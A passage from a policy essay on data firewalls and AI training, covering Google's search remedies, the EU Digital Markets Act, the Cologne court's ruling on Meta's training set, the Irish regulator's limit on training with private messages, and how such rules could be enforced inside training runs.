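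Radsch correctly says that the remedy does little to disrupt the flow of data between Google's products. Radsch also says the court did not consider how the search monopoly helps Google in AI when it set the remedies. That criticism is unfair, because the court extended the remedies to the Gemini app for that reason.

Data sharing helps competition in search by taking away some of the benefit Google gained unlawfully and giving rivals something to build with. Its value to AI developers is less certain. MediaPost's *Google AI Created Unknowns In Judge's Search Remedies* explains that a company qualifies only if it meets security standards and presents a plan to compete in general search or search advertising. A developer that only wanted better training data would not qualify. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which has studied search remedies in detail, fears that the court narrowed the data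 sharing so much that it may be ineffective.

Abbott and Marar argue that forcing companies to go further and share their data would also discourage them from investing in the services that generate it, and that each recipient would be another place from which private information could leak. Mehta himself accepted that protecting privacy would not be easy.

### Leading models and personal assistants

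In late 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and only Google owns an older consumer platform. Meta is not among them, despite owning social networks. Manne and Auer's observation has therefore held up for nearly three years, and it is hard to argue that a company needs a platform's private data to build a leading model. Anthropic and OpenAI did need a lot of money, some of which came from the platforms. Abbott and Marar put Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at about $14 billion and note that Amazon has made billions available to Anthropic. This funding is a reason to worry about dependence on large companies, but a data firewall would not address that dependence.

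An AI assistant raises a different problem, because even with a good model it needs its user's files and searches to find a contract or something they looked up in March. The critics' substitutes can't supply these, since the information isn't on the public web and synthetic data doesn't contain the user's real records. Abbott and Marar's point that the right data matters more than volume favours the platform here, since it already holds the right data. Their reassurance about switching costs mostly concerns developers, who can design an application to work with several models, and doesn't cover someone whose last fifteen years of mail are with one company.

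However, if a mail provider lets outside assistants connect on the same terms as its own, any of them can search a user's mailbox with the user's permission. The platform's advantage therefore comes mainly from controlling the connection, which fits Radsch's argument about access. A rule requiring equal access would address this more directly than a full ban on cross-use, which would make the platform's assistant worse without improving anyone else's. A consent rule would keep the platform's assistant useful, but the platform could still make it much easier to connect than a competitor's.

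The French competition authority has asked for views on building conversational agents into companies' existing services, according to ICLE's comments on the consultation. In a separate paper, ICLE argues against mechanically applying ideas about older platforms to assistants. That is reasonable, but the success of Anthropic and OpenAI in building models doesn't settle whether platform data gives an advantage. Evidence is missing on how much built-in access to personal data improves an assistant, and how many people stay with it for that reason.

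### What users would lose

Besides blocking retrieval from a user's mailbox, a full ban on cross-use would have drawbacks that are harder to notice. It would stop a company from using what someone watches on its video site to improve that person's search results, or using typos from searches to correct spelling in email. Data isn't used up when a second service uses it, so users would lose improvements that may cost the company little to provide. Platforms also use data to subsidise free products, and a company that earned less from it might charge more or offer less.

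Few effects have been measured, and the closest figures concern the GDPR, the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018, rather than a data firewall. Abbott and Marar cite research suggesting that, after the GDPR was introduced, people used 21% more search terms and visited 16% more websites before completing an online transaction. They also report that investment in new companies fell and that small businesses suffered disproportionately, while Google, Amazon and Meta found it easier to obtain consent.

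These results are a warning about badly designed data rules, but they don't apply directly to a data firewall. The GDPR restricts collecting data as well as reusing it, and it applies to small companies too. A firewall would apply only to dominant platforms, and it would let a search engine keep learning from its own searches. It would probably do less harm to ordinary search, with most of the loss falling on products that combine several services.

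Firewalls could also harm competition. Manne and Auer suggested in 2024 that the older platforms might be OpenAI's most serious challengers, so holding them back could protect its lead. This looks like one of their better arguments now that Google is among the three strongest developers. ChatGPT still had 61.3% of the chatbot market in December 2025, against 14.6% for Gemini, according to figures Abbott and Marar cite. A firewall around Google's search and email data would not cover the conversations OpenAI collects through ChatGPT.

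*Computational Presumptions Applied to AI Markets* (Ribera Martínez, 2026) argues that bans on combining data across services undermine the way language models work. To keep the benefits of pooled data, it proposes that regulators instead accept privacy-preserving techniques, with measurable thresholds for balancing privacy against usefulness. These techniques seem promising for training, where a model can learn general patterns without retaining details about individuals, but they are less suited to an assistant that has to find one person's booking. They also wouldn't remove a platform's advantage in training, because a company that trained on a billion mailboxes under strict privacy safeguards would still have learned from data its rivals couldn't use.

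## How European rules on cross-using data have been applied to AI training

The European Union's Digital Markets Act already resembles a data firewall. It applies to gatekeepers, companies that the European Commission has designated as controlling an important gateway between businesses and users. Most of their duties apply to particular core platform services, such as a search engine or a social network. Legislators finished the text in September 2022, two months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so courts and regulators have had to work out how it applies to AI training.

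### Consent for users' data, a ban for business data

Article 5(2) bars a gatekeeper from combining personal data from a core platform service with personal data from its other services, or cross-using it in services it provides separately, unless the user consents. In October 2025 the Commission and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, published draft guidelines on this rule. A gatekeeper must offer people who refuse a less personalised but otherwise equivalent service, and it may not ask them again for the same purpose within a year. It also can't rely on "legitimate interest", a ground in the GDPR that lets a company use data without consent if its interest outweighs the individual's.

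Losing legitimate interest as a legal ground matters a great deal for AI training, because companies that rely on it usually offer an opt-out, and the data of everyone who does nothing goes into the model. Under Article 5(2), the data of people who ignore a consent request stays out. The rule is still much weaker than a full ban on cross-use, because a gatekeeper that persuades most of its users to agree can use most of its data.

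Article 6(2) bars a gatekeeper from using non-public data from its business users, or from their customers, to compete with those businesses. It has no exception for consent. The ban covers aggregated figures as well as individual records, whether or not the data is personal. It closely resembles the data rule in the American bill that Congress never passed. Like the Zero Trust framework's version, it may not cover a general-purpose model trained on merchants' records.

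Article 5(2) of the Digital Markets Act doesn't cover anonymised search logs, because they are no longer personal data. The draft guidelines confirm that it also doesn't cover a service that uses only data it collects from its own users. Google therefore doesn't need consent under the Act to use search queries to improve search, or a chatbot that counts as part of search, though the GDPR still applies. A company that isn't a gatekeeper has no duties under the Act, however many people use its chatbot.

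Article 5(2) also leaves a gap for email. The Commission decided in September 2023 not to designate Gmail, so the article doesn't restrict moving emails from Gmail to another undesignated service. The Bundeskartellamt partly filled this gap on 5 October 2023, when it announced commitments from Google covering more than 25 services outside the Act, including Gmail and Google Assistant. Google must let users choose whether it may combine data from these services or cross-use it in services provided separately. The authority obtained the commitments under a 2021 German law aimed at companies with power across many markets. The commitments also rely on user consent, and they protect only users in Germany.

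### Meta's training set in the Cologne court

On 14 April 2025 Meta announced that it would train its AI on what adults in Europe had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram, including comments, photos, videos and activity in public groups. Training would start on 27 May. On 12 May Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer association, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an interim order to stop it. The association primarily asked the court to forbid the training unless Meta had a better legal ground than legitimate interest. As a fallback, it asked the court to stop Meta from pooling data from the two networks without consent. Meta also planned to use people's conversations with its AI, but the association left those out of the case.

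The court refused both requests on 23 May. It accepted that posts from two core platform services would go into one training set, partly stripped of identifying details and broken into pieces. But it held that "combining" data means deliberately linking data about the same person, and Meta would not match anyone's Facebook posts with their Instagram posts. In effect, the court read the Act's ban on combining data as a no-linking rule, the version of a firewall that barely restricts pretraining.

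The court relied mostly on the ban's history. The ban grew out of the German Facebook case, which concerned individual accounts, and the judges saw no sign that legislators had considered AI. They also found support in an April 2025 Commission decision on Meta's advertising, which described combination as concerning the same person, but they admitted that the excerpt Meta had given them didn't show whether this was a complete definition.

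The judges acknowledged that some German scholars consider pooling data for AI training a combination, and that such pooling produces the kind of advantage the Act aims to prevent. But they reasoned that Article 5 is a closed list, so a practice can frustrate the Act's purpose without breaching it. They also argued that the option to consent makes sense only if the company is linking one person's records. This seems wrong, because a company can ask each user whether their posts may go into a common training set and leave out the posts of anyone who refuses.

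The court used the Bundeskartellamt's 2019 decision against Facebook to explain why pooling was different. PPC Land's *AI training exemption saves Meta from DMA data combination penalties* therefore overstates the conflict when it describes the ruling as directly contradicting that decision.

The law firm Freshfields (2025) found the dismissal convincing, but the law professor Paulina Jo Pesch disagreed in *AI hot mess* (2025). She points out that the closed-list argument is a reason not to stretch a rule beyond its wording, whereas the court read "combining" more narrowly than the word requires. She also thinks it doesn't matter that legislators weren't picturing AI, because they clearly wanted to stop gatekeepers from exploiting the personal data they had accumulated, whatever the technology. But she accepts that probably nobody, including Meta, yet knows whether social media posts will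 improve its models much.

Pesch also reports that the judges said at the hearing on 22 May that the plan would clearly breach the ban on combination, then ruled the opposite way the next day. Her account comes from two people who attended, one of them on the claimant's side. She notes that judges may change their minds after a hearing. The objections to their reasoning don't depend on this account.

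The ruling is less conclusive than it seems because the court issued it eleven days after the association applied, following only a summary examination. In such proceedings, the court could not ask the Commission for an opinion or refer the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In June 2025, after the training had begun, a Dutch foundation, SOMI, applied to another German court, in Schleswig-Holstein. That court dismissed the application on 12 August for lack of urgency, because SOMI had known of Meta's plans since April. It therefore did not decide whether pooling data counts as combining it.

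### Whether a cross-use claim would have done better

The Cologne judges noted that the association had not relied on the separate ban on cross-use. That ban fits the facts better because it doesn't require a link between two records or a second source of data. If Meta used Instagram posts in a separate service without consent, it would breach the ban even if it used no Facebook data. The draft guidelines give the example of a gatekeeper using someone's likes or viewing history even once in another of its services.

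Meta could have answered that training a model on posts isn't the same as using them in a service, because the chatbot receives only the model's weights. If a court accepted this, the ban would have little effect on AI, since a gatekeeper could turn any data into weights before moving it to another service.

Meta might also have argued that its AI assistant supports Facebook and Instagram, because the Act doesn't require consent for cross-use between services provided together. The EDPB and the Commission would allow this only where the services are closely connected, as when a marketplace passes a buyer's details to its own payment service. The gatekeeper could use only the data strictly necessary for that function, and keep it only for as long as the function requires. This defence looks weak because running a chatbot doesn't seem to require years of users' holiday photos, and a model retains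 what it learned from them indefinitely.

A cross-use claim would therefore probably have been stronger than the one that failed. It might still have lost in interim proceedings, where the judges could have repeated their point that legislators did not have AI in mind. Even a successful claim would not have stopped Meta from using Instagram data to train a model used only within Instagram.

### The draft guidelines

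In the draft's most useful passage for AI, the EDPB and the Commission treat personalising content, personalising advertisements and developing services as separate purposes. A gatekeeper needs separate consent to combine or cross-use data for each one. If developing services includes training a model, as it naturally would, someone who agrees to a personalised video feed has not agreed to AI training.

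The draft's section on Article 5(2) never mentions AI training, and its examples of combining data involve using a person's interests or behaviour to show them personalised content. Meta could cite those examples in support of the Cologne ruling, while Meta's critics could cite the draft's passage on service development against the ruling.

The exemptions are narrow. A gatekeeper may combine data without consent if another law obliges it to, for instance to detect fraud, but it should keep that data separate to prevent its reuse for other purposes. This small firewall within the consent rule would prevent an AI team from using records merged by a fraud team. Gatekeepers may also combine data without consent to protect someone's vital interests or perform a public task, though this should be very rare for commercial companies, according to the draft.

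According to the European Commission's *Commission and EDPB publish contributions to the consultation* (2026), the consultation received more than 100 responses, including some from gatekeepers and trade associations. The Commission reported broad support for the initiative but did not summarise the objections. It expected to adopt the final guidelines in the last quarter of 2026, but they did not appear to have been published by early December. Once adopted, they will still be only guidance, which the Court of Justice could reject.

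### The Irish limit on private messages

The clearest restriction on AI training so far has come from privacy law. On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the largest technology companies under the GDPR, published its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*. Several companies, which the regulator did not name, had planned to train models on data that their AI agents or similar tools extracted from private message services, such as email. They committed not to do so after what the regulator called extensive engagement.

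The regulator considers training AI on private communications a serious intrusion and a breach of the GDPR. It draws particular attention to people who write to someone with an AI agent and probably don't know that the agent can read their messages. The statement doesn't forbid an agent from looking up a flight time in an email, although the regulator is still examining other risks from agents. The statement therefore comes close to the data minimisation rule that AI Now and its partners proposed in 2023.

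For private messages, this protection is stronger than anything in the Digital Markets Act. It applies whether or not the company is dominant or the records are linked, and regardless of where one service ends and another begins. But it depends on commitments that the regulator has described but not published with the statement, and outsiders can't easily check whether the companies keep them. It also doesn't cover search histories or public posts, because they are not private communications. For those, the regulator reminds people of their right to opt out.

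### Chatbots and cloud services under the Act

The Act's list of core platform services includes virtual assistants and cloud computing but has no category for chatbots or foundation models. The Commission designated no virtual assistants or cloud services in its first round, in September 2023. But Article 5(2) covers data moving from a designated service to any other service of the same company, so Google can't use search data in a separate chatbot without consent, even if the chatbot isn't designated.

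Cloud services are closer to designation. *Microsoft, Amazon Cloud face new scrutiny under EU internet rules* (EUbusiness, 2026) reported that on 25 June 2026 the Commission took the preliminary view that it should designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Neither service meets the Act's numerical thresholds. According to the Chinese outlet TMTPost (2026), the Commission pointed to their entrenched position and the cost of switching, and found that AI tools had become a decisive factor in companies' choice of cloud provider. *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) described a draft decision, but no final decision had been reported by early December.

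If designated, the two companies would have six months to comply. Article 6(2) would then probably matter more than the consent rule, because most cloud customers are businesses. That article would address von Thun and Hanley's worry about cloud companies training their own AI on customers' data.

### Enforcing a firewall inside a training run

If a company trains a model on data that a firewall bars it from using, it can delete the documents but cannot easily remove their influence on the model's weights. The same problem arises when users withdraw consent. The company may also have built the model into its search engine, messaging app and office software, so one breach affects them all.

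An enforcer therefore needs to know where the training data came from. The company would have to label each document with the service that supplied it and keep that label while engineers clean and mix the data. Labelling can conflict with privacy, because the de-identification and splitting that reassured the Cologne court could also make a post harder to trace. The EU's AI Act helps a little by requiring developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The Commission's template for the summary includes a question about whether they used data from their other services, but companies report this themselves.

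Regulators can sometimes test the model itself. In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a copyright case, the Munich court LG München I held that a language model contains a copy of a text it has memorised. The court accepted a comparison of the original with the model's answers to simple prompts as proof of memorisation. A regulator could look for private emails in the same way, and finding one would be strong evidence of a breach. A failed search would prove little, because a model can learn from a billion emails how people arrange meetings without being able to reproduce any of them.

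Separate training runs would make breaches easier to undo. A company could build its base model from permitted data and add data from a particular service only when fine-tuning a version for that service. If a court objected, the company could discard that version and keep the base. According to Pesch, the judges at the Cologne hearing suggested that Meta first train on data from only one of its networks, and Meta replied that this was impossible. That is hard to accept as a technical claim, since developers choose what goes into a training set. A second run would, however, take time and money.

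Even when models are trained in separate runs, information from restricted data can pass between them through synthetic data. An email team could train a model on real mailboxes, have it write millions of invented emails, and give those to the chatbot team. No real message would cross the firewall, and the invented ones might not count as personal data, but the chatbot would still learn from the mailboxes. To prevent this, the firewall would have to cover a model's output as well as its weights. That could become very burdensome because developers routinely use older models to filter data and grade answers for newer ones, so the restrictions on a single dataset could extend to almost everything a company builds.

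As a last resort, regulators can order a company to delete a model. The FTC required the photo app Everalbum to do this in 2021 with face-recognition models built on users' pictures, and made a similar demand of the diet company WW in 2022 over children's data. Europe's privacy regulators said in a joint opinion in December 2024 that they could also order a company to erase a model developed with unlawfully processed data. But it is much easier to order a small company to delete its algorithm than to order a gatekeeper to delete a model that took months to train and runs in dozens of products. Deletion may also come too late. Meta has released versions of its Llama models for anyone to download, and no order against Meta could retrieve those copies.

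Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. If it finds a gatekeeper in breach at least three times within eight years, it can also order structural remedies, including the sale of a business. Neither fines nor structural remedies remove what a model has already learned, so an order before training starts is far more useful than one afterwards. Courts have to decide on such orders quickly and with little evidence, as the Cologne judges did four days before Meta began training.
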